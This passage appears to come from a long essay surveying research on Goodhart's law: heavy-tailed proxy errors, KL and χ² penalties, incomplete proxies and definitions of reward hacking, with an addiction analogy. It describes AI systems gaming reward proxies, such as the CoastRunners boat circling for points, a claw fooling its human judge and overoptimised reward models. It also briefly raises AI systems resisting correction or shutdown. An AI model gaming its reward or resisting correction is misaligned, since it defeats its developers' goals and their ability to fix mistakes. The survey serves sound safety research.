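| Evenly spread between 0 and 1 | Power law | The goal rises and then falls back to its average (strong effect) |
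| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail than the goal's | The proxy becomes an excellent guide |
| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail than the goal's | The correlation becomes negative (strong effect) |

The negative correlation arises even when the error has nothing to do with the goal. A power law has no typical scale, so an error that has to be large is likely to be much larger than necessary. Suppose the density of the error falls as 1/x⁴ and we keep only options that score at least 11. An option with a goal value of 1 needs an error of at least 10, and one with a goal value of 0 needs at least 11. Errors that meet the minimum average 1.5 times that minimum, so the better option scores 16 on average and the worse one 16.5. Among the options that pass the threshold, a higher score is therefore slight evidence of a worse option.

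"Harmful" here means worse than stopping earlier. When the goal is evenly spread and the error follows a power law, stronger selection first raises the expected goal value, then lowers it back to what choosing at random would give.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest a rough warning level: selecting a share of options smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal, may be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, that means keeping at least the top 14 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. Following this rule would rule out almost all selective hiring, admissions and prizes. But the rule comes from particular distributions and can be far too strict. It implies that the false-bonus proxy becomes dangerous at the top 10 per cent, but the expected value peaks at about one option in 900. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's own example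 with two power laws, the harm began only at about one option in four million.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang think heavy-tailed errors may arise when an algorithm changes the people it serves. In a small simulation, a program recommended content to a user whose wishes drifted towards what it had already shown. The designers' measure overestimated the weight of the user's original taste tenfold, and so underestimated what El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the user's addiction. Across 100,000 settings of the program, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The setting that scored highest on the measure scored 986 on the goal, while the best setting for the goal scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that this is not compelling evidence about real systems. The simulation does show how a designer could choose badly despite a high correlation and a correct estimate of the user's original taste.

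### When the error depends on the goal

In practice, a proxy's error is often related to an option's true value. For example, the people who cheat in an exam may be those who know the least. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that this can make the outcome much worse. They describe a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every goal value, but has a thicker tail for worse options. As selection gets harder, the expected goal value of the selected options falls without limit.

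Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, examine two kinds of dependence. In the first, goal and error both follow bell curves and may be correlated. Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error, and c their covariance, which is positive when they tend to rise together. When we keep only options that score above a high threshold m, the expected goal value is approximately

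m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the goal accounts for about 67 per cent of the threshold score if c = 0. The share falls to 60 per cent if c = 0.5 and rises to 75 per cent if c = −0.25. As long as the goal varies more than the error, selection keeps helping, even though the correlation among the selected options goes to zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this a *benign* Goodhart effect. A near-zero correlation among the selected options therefore does not by itself show that optimisation has stopped working.

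If the error varies more than the goal and is strongly negatively correlated with it, the formula can give a negative result. But the proxy would then be negatively correlated with the goal from the start, so nobody who checked would choose it.

In the second case, the error has a heavy tail and large errors tend to go with low goal values. The average goal value falls from 1 towards its minimum of 0, and it falls faster when the error has a somewhat lighter power-law tail. With a minimum error of 1 and a threshold of 10, the expected goal value is about 0.01 if the density of the error falls as 1/x³, and about 0.001 if it falls as 1/x⁴. Large errors are rarer with the lighter tail, but each one is a clearer sign of a bad option.

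Majka and El-Mhamdi use stricter definitions than the 2024 paper. They call an effect strong only if the goal falls to its minimum, and weak if the goal merely stays below its maximum. An evenly spread goal with an independent power-law error therefore shows an effect that is strong by the 2024 paper's definition but weak by theirs.

Dependence can make selection harmful even when nothing has a heavy tail. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers answers that are either right or wrong, with bell-shaped scores for each group. Right answers score higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out. A wider search at first helps and then does harm, because the highest scores eventually come from wrong answers. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

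N = exp[(difference between the averages)² / (2 × (difference between the standard deviations)²)]

If right answers score 1 point higher on average, and the standard deviations are 1 for right answers and 1.25 for wrong ones, the crossover comes at about 3,000 answers. If right answers average only 0.5 points higher, it comes at about 7. Gui and colleagues found a similar effect in simulations. When worse options had more variable scores, bell-shaped errors could make the top scorer worse than a random choice.

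### Why a penalty for change may not help

Developers who train a language model on a reward model usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. They hope that the reward model is accurate for the kinds of answers the starting policy gives, and that a policy which stays close will avoid its worst errors. Training then maximises

expected reward − β × KL(P, Q)

where P is the new policy, Q is the starting policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far P has moved from Q. It is the sum, over all possible answers x, of P(x) × log[P(x)/Q(x)].

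*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail. If rewards under the starting policy have a heavy tail, a policy can have an average reward as high as we like while its KL divergence from the starting policy is as small as we like.

In their proof, they construct such a policy by choosing a very large reward, t, and raising the chance of a reward above t to 10/t. They slightly reduce the chances of all other answers in proportion. The extreme answers then add roughly 10 or more to the average reward, however large t is. The table compares how far this change moves two starting policies. In the heavy-tailed one, the original chance of a reward above t is 1/t³, and in the exponential one it is e^(−t).

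| Reward threshold t | New share of answers above t | KL cost with a heavy tail | KL cost with an exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.94 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can get the same gain by making its extreme answers rarer but more extreme, and the penalty falls towards zero as it does so. With the exponential tail, extreme answers were originally so unlikely that making them even slightly common still carries a large penalty.

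If the extreme rewards are all errors, the policy can earn more reward without serving the goal any better. It behaves as before almost all the time and occasionally gives an answer that the reward model wildly overrates. Kwa and colleagues use the term *catastrophic Goodhart* when a policy gets an arbitrarily high reward but serves the goal no better than the starting policy did, even if it serves the goal no worse.

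The theorem proves that such policies exist, but training may not produce them. Kwa and colleagues think an ordinary penalty will more likely lead to large increases in both reward and divergence, which could allow real improvement. They are more pessimistic about training that holds the divergence at a fixed level. Once the average reward is very high, a policy could gain more reward by making its rare overrated answers more extreme than by keeping its other answers good.

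Limiting the size of the reward prevents the problem but can introduce another error. A program that trades shares would treat a large loss and a ruinous one as equally bad if both received the same minimum reward.

Kwa and colleagues also tested whether two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha, have heavy tails. Rewards for 16,000 short answers from the chatbot Llama 7B-chat roughly followed a bell curve. Rewards for 30,000 strings of random text did too with the Pythia model, but the results for Starling were ambiguous. The researchers then used a search method to find text that Starling would overrate. A policy that produced the best of this text 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 but gain less than 0.03 in average reward, whereas the theorem describes an enormous gain with a small KL divergence.

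These results are reassuring about the two models, but limited. No search can cover all possible text, and a reward's bell shape is only indirect evidence about its error. Kwa and colleagues prove that the goal can keep improving without limit as the penalty weakens, but only if the error is light-tailed and independent of the goal. They doubt that real errors are independent, and think dependence explains why other researchers had already seen quality fall after too much training on a reward model.

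Kwa and colleagues use a simple case to show what can happen when the error depends on the goal value. Goal values follow a standard normal distribution. Options with goal values between −1 and 1 have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other options have no error. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every goal value, but a mediocre option with a large positive error is still far more likely to score 6 than an error-free option is to be worth 6. Kwa and colleagues state that the expected goal value goes to 0 as selection becomes harder. The limit is actually 1, because an option worth 1 needs a smaller error than an option worth 0 to reach the same score, but with either limit the expected goal value stops improving.

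A different penalty might remove the problem with heavy tails. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes the *Rényi divergence*, which more heavily penalizes making any particular answer much more likely than before. For the heavy-tailed policy in the table, a common version (order 2) gives penalties of about 9.2, 11.5 and 18.4, so the penalty now rises as the answers become more extreme. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on this divergence also limits the rise in reward for a wide class of heavy tails, but that class excludes power laws like the one in the table.

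Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by training a small language model on rewards they had deliberately made heavy-tailed by raising each score to a high power while keeping its sign. A stronger reward model's rating of the answers rose and then collapsed with the KL penalty, but was much more stable with the Rényi penalty. The experiment shows that the mechanism can operate in real training, but not that it usually does, since they agree that open reward models often look light-tailed. Their theorem also limits only the reward, so a policy could stay within the limit and still do badly if its errors depend on the goal.

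### From an unknown breaking point to a limit

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) use these results to argue for a principled limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. Their premises are that developers cannot write down exactly what they want, and that training doesn't perfectly achieve even what they do write down. The tails of the resulting error determine whether further optimisation helps or harms. But nobody can express the goal mathematically, so nobody can know what those tails look like or say in advance where the harm will begin. Developers could limit optimisation by stopping training early to leave a safety margin, or by restricting what the model can represent.

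The two gaps are hard to deny, but Maier and colleagues have a weaker argument for calling a strong Goodhart effect a "plausible default". They reason that human preferences are complex, so the error can grow in many directions that the proxy leaves out. This alone doesn't produce a heavy tail, because the sum of many small, independent errors tends towards a bell curve. A heavy tail requires a few errors that can outweigh all the others, and the tests by Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of them. Dependence between error and goal is a better reason for concern, because it can cause harm even with light tails.

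Developers can still learn about a goal they cannot define, because people can often recognise a good result when they see one. Gui and colleagues looked for problems among the highest-scoring answers, using answers they could check for correctness. In six of 65 combinations of reward model and task, answers in the top eighth of scores were correct less often than average. All six involved writing code. They used half of the data to choose a limit on N, the number of answers to choose from, for each combination and the other half to test it. In those six cases, the limit raised the share of correct answers by about 9 percentage points compared with choosing the highest-scoring of 32 answers.

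But this method works only within the range that developers have tested. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations, results were still improving at 512 options, although in theory they must eventually fall back to the average. Maier and colleagues are therefore right that past success doesn't show the next increase in optimisation will be safe. It is also much harder to check whether a person's long-term wellbeing has improved than whether a program works.

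We can't set a safety margin without at least a rough idea of where the danger begins. In the false-bonus example, someone who stopped at 10 options for safety would get an expected value of 1.54 instead of the 2.94 available at 1,000. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe unless its proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the goal. It also proves that, with far less information, some proxy can still improve on the present if the agent's abilities are limited enough. The second result supports having a limit but again doesn't show a developer how to find it.

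Whether a limit on optimisation is worth the lost benefits depends on how bad the harm could be and whether people could reverse it. When errors are independent, too much optimisation wastes the gains, but a developer who notices can go back to an earlier version. Maier and colleagues fear that a capable AI system would resist correction and people would permanently lose control of it. This fear depends on the separate claim that instrumental convergence will lead AI systems to protect themselves and gain resources. If that claim is right, a cautious limit could be justified even if it meant giving up large benefits, because developers might not get a chance to correct a mistake. Otherwise, they could increase optimisation in stages, check the goal independently at each stage, and stop when the results get worse.

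## When a proxy leaves out part of the goal

A proxy can be accurate about everything it measures and still mislead, because it measures only part of what somebody wants. For example, a test may record exactly how well pupils do arithmetic but nothing about their curiosity. The failure arises because time and money are limited, so an agent that devotes more of them to the measured part has less left for the rest. This can happen without measurement error or a heavy tail.

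### Why employers pay less for what they can measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers whether schools should pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect this to make teachers work harder, while critics expect teachers to neglect creative thinking, writing and speaking, which standardised tests mostly miss. In the paper's model, both effects can occur, and the school has to decide how strong the incentive should be.

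Suppose the school can measure the teaching of basic skills exactly but cannot measure the teaching of higher-order thinking at all. The best bonus for each unit of effort on basic skills is then

bonus = B₁ − k × B₂

Here B₁ is the value to the school of a unit of effort on basic skills, B₂ is the value of a unit of effort on thinking skills, and k is how much effort on thinking skills a teacher drops for each unit added to basic skills. If B₁ is 10, B₂ is 8 and k is 0.5, the best bonus is 6, even though the effort it rewards is worth 10. If B₂ is instead 12 and k is 1, the formula gives −2, so even a small bonus does harm. Sometimes teaching one skill makes it easier to teach the other, so k is negative. If k is −0.25 and B₂ is 8, the best bonus rises to 12. Noise in test scores also lowers the best bonus, because teachers who dislike risk want compensation for an uncertain income.

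It can also be best to pay no bonus at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that home renovation contracts rarely reward builders for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. In their model, a builder will work a certain number of hours for a fixed fee and doesn't mind how those hours are split between speed and care, so any bonus for speed leads the builder to spend all of them on speed. If a job done without care is worthless to the homeowner, a fixed fee is best, even for a builder who is indifferent to risk. Contracts for commercial buildings often reward speed, perhaps because commercial buyers can specify and check quality.

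The extreme result depends on the assumptions that an hour of care and an hour of speed are equally tiring and that people do some work without a bonus. A builder who did nothing unless paid for each task would neglect quality under a fixed fee too.

Besides weakening incentives, employers can put the easily measured tasks in one job with strong incentives and the rest in another with a fixed wage. They can also restrict activities that compete for a worker's time. *Misaligned Agents* (2026) considers managers who allocate a firm's resources, and argues that paying them more for the poorly measured part of their work would only encourage gaming. It proposes choosing different managers instead.

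Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, separates a measure's distortion, which is its tendency to reward the wrong mix of activities, from its risk, which is its noise. The amounts that each activity adds to the goal form one arrow, and the amounts that each adds to the measure form another. The distortion is the angle between the arrows. If the cost of effort rises with its square and neither employer nor worker minds risk, the best bonus is proportional to the cosine of the angle, and their joint gain is proportional to the cosine squared. At 60 degrees, the best bonus is half what it would be for an undistorted measure with an arrow of the same length, and the gain is a quarter as large.

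### When the agent uses up what the proxy ignores

Reducing a bonus changes a teacher's behaviour because teaching is tiring and a small bonus may not be worth the effort. It doesn't change the choice of a program that only maximises a score, since the same option still scores highest when every score is halved. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study what happens when such a program maximises a proxy that leaves out part of the goal.

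As in Neth's model, resources are limited and the proxy leaves out at least one good that matters. The goal rises with the amount of every good, and the proxy rises with the amount of each good it includes. The agent changes the world gradually and eventually raises the proxy to its highest possible value.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising an incomplete proxy will eventually push the goal down to any level, however low, if two conditions hold. First, for every such level, the set of achievable situations at least that good is closed and bounded, so a change that continues for long enough in any direction leads to a situation that is either impossible or worse than that level. Second, a good that the proxy ignores can fall far enough. If the first condition fails, an agent can maximise at least one incomplete proxy without this guaranteed loss.

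Suppose, for example, that two goods, in amounts a and b, share 10 units of resources, so that a + b ≤ 10. The goal is ln a + ln b, where ln is the natural logarithm, and the proxy is a alone. Because of the logarithm, each extra unit of a good adds less value than the one before, and the goal's value falls without limit as either amount approaches zero.

| a (the proxy) | b (ignored) | Goal | Resources left over |
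|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.39 | 6 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 0 |
| 9.58 | 0.42 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 | 0 |

At first the agent can raise a with unused resources, and the goal's value doubles. Once those run out, it can raise a only by taking from b. The goal's value then falls, returning to its starting level when a reaches about 9.58 and dropping without limit as b approaches zero. Someone who watched only the early stage would think the proxy was excellent. The best division is 5 units of each, which gives a goal value of 3.22.

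Strictly, the theorem requires the goal to be defined for negative amounts too, but negative numbers have no logarithm. Measuring each good by its logarithm from the start solves this without changing any of the figures.

Both conditions matter. If something in the example guaranteed at least one unit of b, the agent would stop at (9, 1) with the goal at 2.20, still well above the start. If the goal were a + b, it would rise from 4 to 10 and stay there, because a unit of a would always make up for a lost unit of b. So an incomplete proxy does lasting damage only when the goods are poor substitutes for each other and the ignored ones can run very low. Neth's condition for harm, Actual Balance, concerns a particular starting point, whereas this theorem covers every starting point because the ignored good can fall as far as necessary.

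Proxies can also fail by rewarding something that isn't part of the goal. In the main example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can reach an end state worth M, but then spends a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. The proxy is correct except that it also gives M/20, or 5 per cent of the largest reward, for each step spent at a stage that is useful only as a means to the end. Suppose a full cycle takes 1,000 steps. Pursuing the end then averages about M/1,000 per step, so under the proxy the agent does fifty times better by staying at the means and never seeking the end.

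### Protecting the ignored goods

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simplest remedy is to keep the goods that the proxy leaves out at their present levels. Any rise in the proxy then also raises the goal, provided the proxy correctly values the goods it includes. In the example, the agent would raise a to 8 and stop. However, a developer who could list every good left out could probably have put many of them in the proxy. Other researchers have tried to limit an agent's overall effect on the world, which removes the need for a list but also rules out large improvements.

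Another remedy is to keep changing the proxy. At (9, 1), one more unit of b is worth far more than one more unit of a, so a person could tell the agent to raise b and stop it at (5, 5). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this cannot help in the worst case, because an agent might destroy a great deal of a good the proxy leaves out for a tiny gain in the proxy. The person would then do best to switch the agent off at once. So they assume an efficient agent, which takes from one good only to produce another. If the proxy contains the goods that matter most at the moment, a small enough change by an efficient agent will help.

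This remedy is hard to carry out because the person must know which goods matter most and notice changes faster than the agent makes them. The agent also mustn't interfere with the person's ability to change the proxy or switch it off. In theory, combining the two remedies approaches the best achievable outcome. The person repeatedly lets the agent trade between the goods that currently matter most and least, while holding all the others fixed. But the person must then understand the whole goal well enough to rank its parts, and people often use a proxy because they can't do that.

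### Proxies that can never mislead

A more cautious developer might look for a proxy that is safe however the agent pursues it. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy *unhackable* if it never ranks two policies in the opposite order from the goal. Ties in either ranking are allowed.

They illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable. It can fail to reward an improvement, but it never rewards a worse choice of rooms more than a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it rewards cleaning the attic more than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. A proxy that ignores differences in value can also be either unhackable or hackable. If the attic,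 bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that rewards all three equally is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, more than cleaning the kitchen alone.

Suppose the robot can also choose at random. Cleaning the attic half the time earns 0.5 from the proxy that ignores the kitchen and is worth 0.5 to the owner. Cleaning the kitchen every time earns 0 from that proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. This proxy was safe before but is now hackable, even though the proxy and the owner's wishes are the same.

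Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, usually counting later steps for less. A policy's expected reward is the sum of each frequency times its reward, so policies with equal expected reward lie on a flat surface, like places at the same height on a tilted board. If the proxy and the goal tilt the board in even slightly different directions, some small change of policy always raises the proxy and lowers the goal. When all policies are available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the goal does, or if one of the two rankings treats every policy as equal.

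Restricting the agent to policies that score almost as high as possible on the proxy, or to policies that rarely act at random, does not solve this, because both sets still leave room for small changes in every direction. But if the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy nearly always exists. We can find one by gradually changing the goal's reward function until two policies first score equally, and stopping before their order reverses.

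*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a gap in the result about finite lists. If the frequencies of all the policies lie on a single line, a reward can only rank the policies in order along that line, rank them in the reverse order, or rank them all equally. Any proxy that doesn't rank them all equally must then completely match or reverse the goal's ranking. The correction excludes this unusual case, and the broader conclusion still holds.

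The 2026 paper also considers agents that have the right reward but predict the effects of their actions inaccurately. Such an agent can prefer a worse policy to a better one. When all policies are available, the agent is sure to avoid this mistake only if its predictions rank them all correctly or rank them all as equal. Even when the agent chooses from a finite list of policies, there may be no useful set of imperfect predictions that prevents the mistake. The paper gives a weaker guarantee for agents that plan over a short enough period.

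These results show that a bad choice exists, but they don't show that training will find it. Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a proxy as hackable even if the only policies it undervalues are ones nobody would find by accident, such as solving climate change while learning to wash dishes. They still recommend using a learned reward to train a policy in a safe setting, then checking the policy itself before using it. This seems sensible even if the definition is too strict, since the results rule out a general proof that the reward is safe.

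### The turn at the boundary

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) use the same description of policies to explain why a proxy often helps first and harms later. The possible frequencies form a bounded region with flat sides, because an agent that takes one action more often must take another less often. The corners of the region are policies that never choose actions at random. The goal and the proxy are each a direction in this space, and the angle between them is zero only if they rank all policies identically.

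Suppose an agent can divide up to six hours between two tasks, X and Y. An hour of X adds 2 to the goal and 1 to the proxy, while an hour of Y adds 1 to the goal and 2 to the proxy. The angle between the goal and proxy vectors is about 37 degrees. This proxy includes both tasks but gets their weights wrong.

| Hours on X | Hours on Y | Proxy | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 10 | 8 |
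| 0 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 12 |

An agent that raises the proxy as fast as possible adds two hours of Y for each hour of X, which also raises the goal. After six hours it reaches the edge of the region and can raise the proxy further only by replacing X with Y, so the goal falls from 8 to 6. If the proxy gave X slightly more weight than Y, the agent would instead replace Y with X and end with six hours of X, which is the best outcome. A small change in the proxy can therefore greatly change where optimisation ends.

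In a real problem the region has many more sides, and the path may turn many times. After each turn, the agent's path points further from the proxy's direction, so each step raises the proxy less and is more likely to lead away from the goal. This explains why failure becomes more likely as optimisation continues, even though the proxy has not changed.

Karwowski and colleagues looked for this pattern in small simulated worlds, including grids, trees and randomly generated environments. Performance on the goal rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. We can't use this figure to estimate how often real AI systems fail, because the researchers drew the goals at random and made each proxy by mixing the goal with a second random reward. In practice, people choose proxies more carefully but also apply them to far more complicated problems.

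If a developer knows the largest possible angle θ between proxy and goal, the geometry gives a rule for when to stop. The developer stops when

proxy gained per unit of distance < sin θ × the largest possible gain per unit of distance

Below this threshold, the path points so far from the proxy that some goal within the angle θ would start to fall. In the example, sin θ is 0.6 and the largest possible gain is about 2.24, so the threshold is 1.34. The gain along the edge is 0.71, so the rule stops the agent at two hours of X and four of Y, before any harm.

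The rule prevented a fall in every experiment, but on average it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment. It is cautious because it guards against a fall in any goal within the angle. For example, a goal that gains 11 from each hour of Y and loses 2 from each hour of X is also about 37 degrees from the proxy. If that were the real goal, stopping at the edge would leave it at 40, while six hours of Y would raise it to 66.

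The rule also fails if the developer underestimates θ. A developer who has an expensive way to measure the goal, such as expert judgement, could use it to estimate θ. Karwowski and colleagues also had to approximate the path in their experiments, because the number of corners grows exponentially with the number of situations. The rule makes most sense where overshooting would be very harmful.

### Comparing a proxy with ordinary behaviour

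*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) treats unhackability as too demanding to be useful and starts instead from how people choose proxies in practice. Someone designing traffic software, for example, may notice that journeys are shorter when cars move faster, and so reward average speed. This is reasonable for ordinary driving. But in a simulation, self-driving cars trained with this reward blocked the slip roads onto a motorway. Traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars stuck on the slip roads waited indefinitely.

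Their definition compares the trained policy with a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation, r, with the goal across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs if a policy trained on the proxy does worse on the goal than the base policy. Requiring a positive correlation excludes rewards that were never sensible stand-ins, which partly answers Kapeller's complaint that many bad proxies were bad from the start.

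The three definitions apply differently to the example with goods a and b. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, the proxy is hackable from the outset because it ranks (9, 1) above (8, 2). Karwowski and colleagues would count any fall below the peak of 2.77 as a failure. If the starting point of (2, 2) represents ordinary behaviour, Laidlaw and colleagues' definition counts only a fall below 1.39. This standard is therefore easier to meet, but a proxy can meet it even when the result is far below the peak.

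Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a guarantee. If we measure gains over the base policy in standard deviations, then

gain in goal ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

χ² (chi-squared) measures how far behaviour has moved. Each pair of situation and action has a ratio of new frequency to old frequency, and χ² is the average of these ratios over what the new policy does, minus 1. With a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the goal must rise by at least 0.5 if χ² is 1. If χ² is 4, the formula gives a lower bound of −0.25, so it no longer guarantees an improvement.

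This suggests training on the proxy minus a penalty for √χ², which penalises rare behaviour much more heavily than the usual KL penalty does. The heavy-tailed policy that gave one-in-a-million answers 10 per cent of the time had a low KL penalty, but its χ² is about 10,000. The Rényi divergence of order 2, which Zhang and colleagues proposed for heavy tails, is the logarithm of 1 + χ², so the two remedies are closely related.

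Developers usually base the penalty on how differently two policies act in the same situation, but small differences can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. One policy gave only slightly less insulin each time, but the patients' blood sugar eventually moved far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore apply the penalty to the situations a policy reaches as well as to its actions.

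They tested it in four simulated tasks and one language-model task. The table shows how well the policies served the goal in the simulations. Higher numbers are better, and the traffic and diabetes scores are in thousands.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy without a penalty | Proxy with a KL penalty on actions | Proxy with a χ² penalty on situations and actions | Training on the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
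| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes treatment | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, training on any of the proxies gave worse results than the base policy. The χ² penalty improved results in all four tasks, and in the diabetes task it did almost as well as training on the goal itself. It helped much less with pandemic policy, where the proxy left out the political damage some decisions cause. Staying close to past behaviour prevented the worst results there but couldn't supply the information missing from the proxy.

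The table somewhat overstates how well all the penalties would work in practice, because it shows each method at the penalty strength that served the goal best. A developer who cannot measure the goal cannot choose the strength this way. The theory suggests a value based on r, but estimating r also requires some independent measurement of the goal. The χ² penalty worked over a wider range of strengths than the usual penalty, so a rough estimate might be enough.

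### How well the models fit a person with a drug

Addiction involves both limited resources and poor substitutes. Time or money spent on heroin is not available for friends or food, and relief from distress does not make up for losing every friend. The ignored goods can also fall very low, since a person can lose a home or die. This suggests that housing and medical care are useful even when they don't reduce drug use. Like the guaranteed unit of b, they limit how much a person can lose.

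But the brain's reward signal does respond to friendship and food, and the rats that chose company over heroin show that the response can be strong. The drug's effect is more like the wrong weights in the example with six hours. Suppose a is relief, b is friendship, and a person maximises 9 ln a + ln b. Relief gets nine times the weight it should, yet the person ends up at (9, 1), where the goal is 2.20, well short of the best possible 3.22 but better than at the starting point of (2, 2).

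For the outcome to be worse than the start, something else must happen. The weight could keep growing, as in Redish's model. At 99 times, the person ends up at (9.9, 0.1) and the goal falls to −0.01. Or the drug could use up the person's resources. If illness or a lost job leaves only 6 units to divide, the original weights give 5.4 units of relief and 0.6 of friendship, and the goal is 1.18, below where it began. This second explanation doesn't require a growing error in the brain, so the evidence against Redish's model doesn't rule it out. It also violates the assumption that the agent is efficient, and the remedy of repeatedly changing the proxy depends on that assumption.

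That remedy also requires someone outside the agent who can change what it pursues. A person cannot rewrite their brain's reward signal as a developer edits a reward, or reduce it as an employer reduces a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom's other suggestion, restricting the competing activity, is easier to apply. The pilots who face random drug tests accept such a restriction, and so does a drinker who keeps no alcohol at home.

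The idea of a base policy fits the start of addiction for the same reason that extremal failure does. The diabetes simulation also resembles a habit that grows a little each day. However, a person who was desperate before taking the drug may be no worse off by this standard, which is Becker and Murphy's point about misery that comes before addiction. The remedy, a penalty for departing from past behaviour, might protect a person who has never used heroin, but it would discourage someone who has used it daily for ten years from stopping.

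## What happens when AI systems are trained on a stand-in reward

In *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), OpenAI describes a program it trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players score points for hitting targets along the course, but not directly for progress towards the finish. OpenAI assumed that a high score would go with finishing quickly. Instead, the program found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but the program still scored 20 per cent more on average than human players.

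The learning worked as intended. DeepMind (2020) notes that the points for hitting targets changed which policy was optimal, so circling would also have been optimal for a more capable learner. Rewarding steps towards a goal doesn't always change the optimal policy. If the boat had gained points for moving closer to the finish and lost as many for moving away, a full circle would have earned nothing. Researchers call rewards of this kind *potential-based*.

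OpenAI suggested adding human feedback, such as people's ratings of how well the program was playing. But human feedback can also go wrong. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball. The claw hovered in front of the ball instead, and the person judging it thought it had grabbed the ball.

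### How hard developers can push a reward model

Finding where a reward model stops being a good guide would take a great many expensive human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and treated its scores as the goal. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these comparisons to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

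They optimised in two ways, by picking the best of n answers and by reinforcement learning. Either way, the gold score typically rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score continued to climb. Two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

best of n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the new policy's distance from the starting policy, measured as the square root of the KL divergence. The starting policy has a gold score of 0. The researchers estimated α and β from the data. A larger β means that the gold score starts to fall sooner.

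The first curve has a slope of α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β). At twice that distance, the score is back to 0. For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so we can also express the distance at the peak as a number of answers, n. The table uses made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
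| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0.00 |

Choosing from 16 answers already gives 90 per cent of the possible gain. Losing the whole gain takes about 24 million answers, because distance grows very slowly with the number of answers. Reinforcement learning isn't limited in this way, since each training step starts from the policy that the previous step produced. The second curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to 0 at about 2.7 times that distance. It can't be right very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

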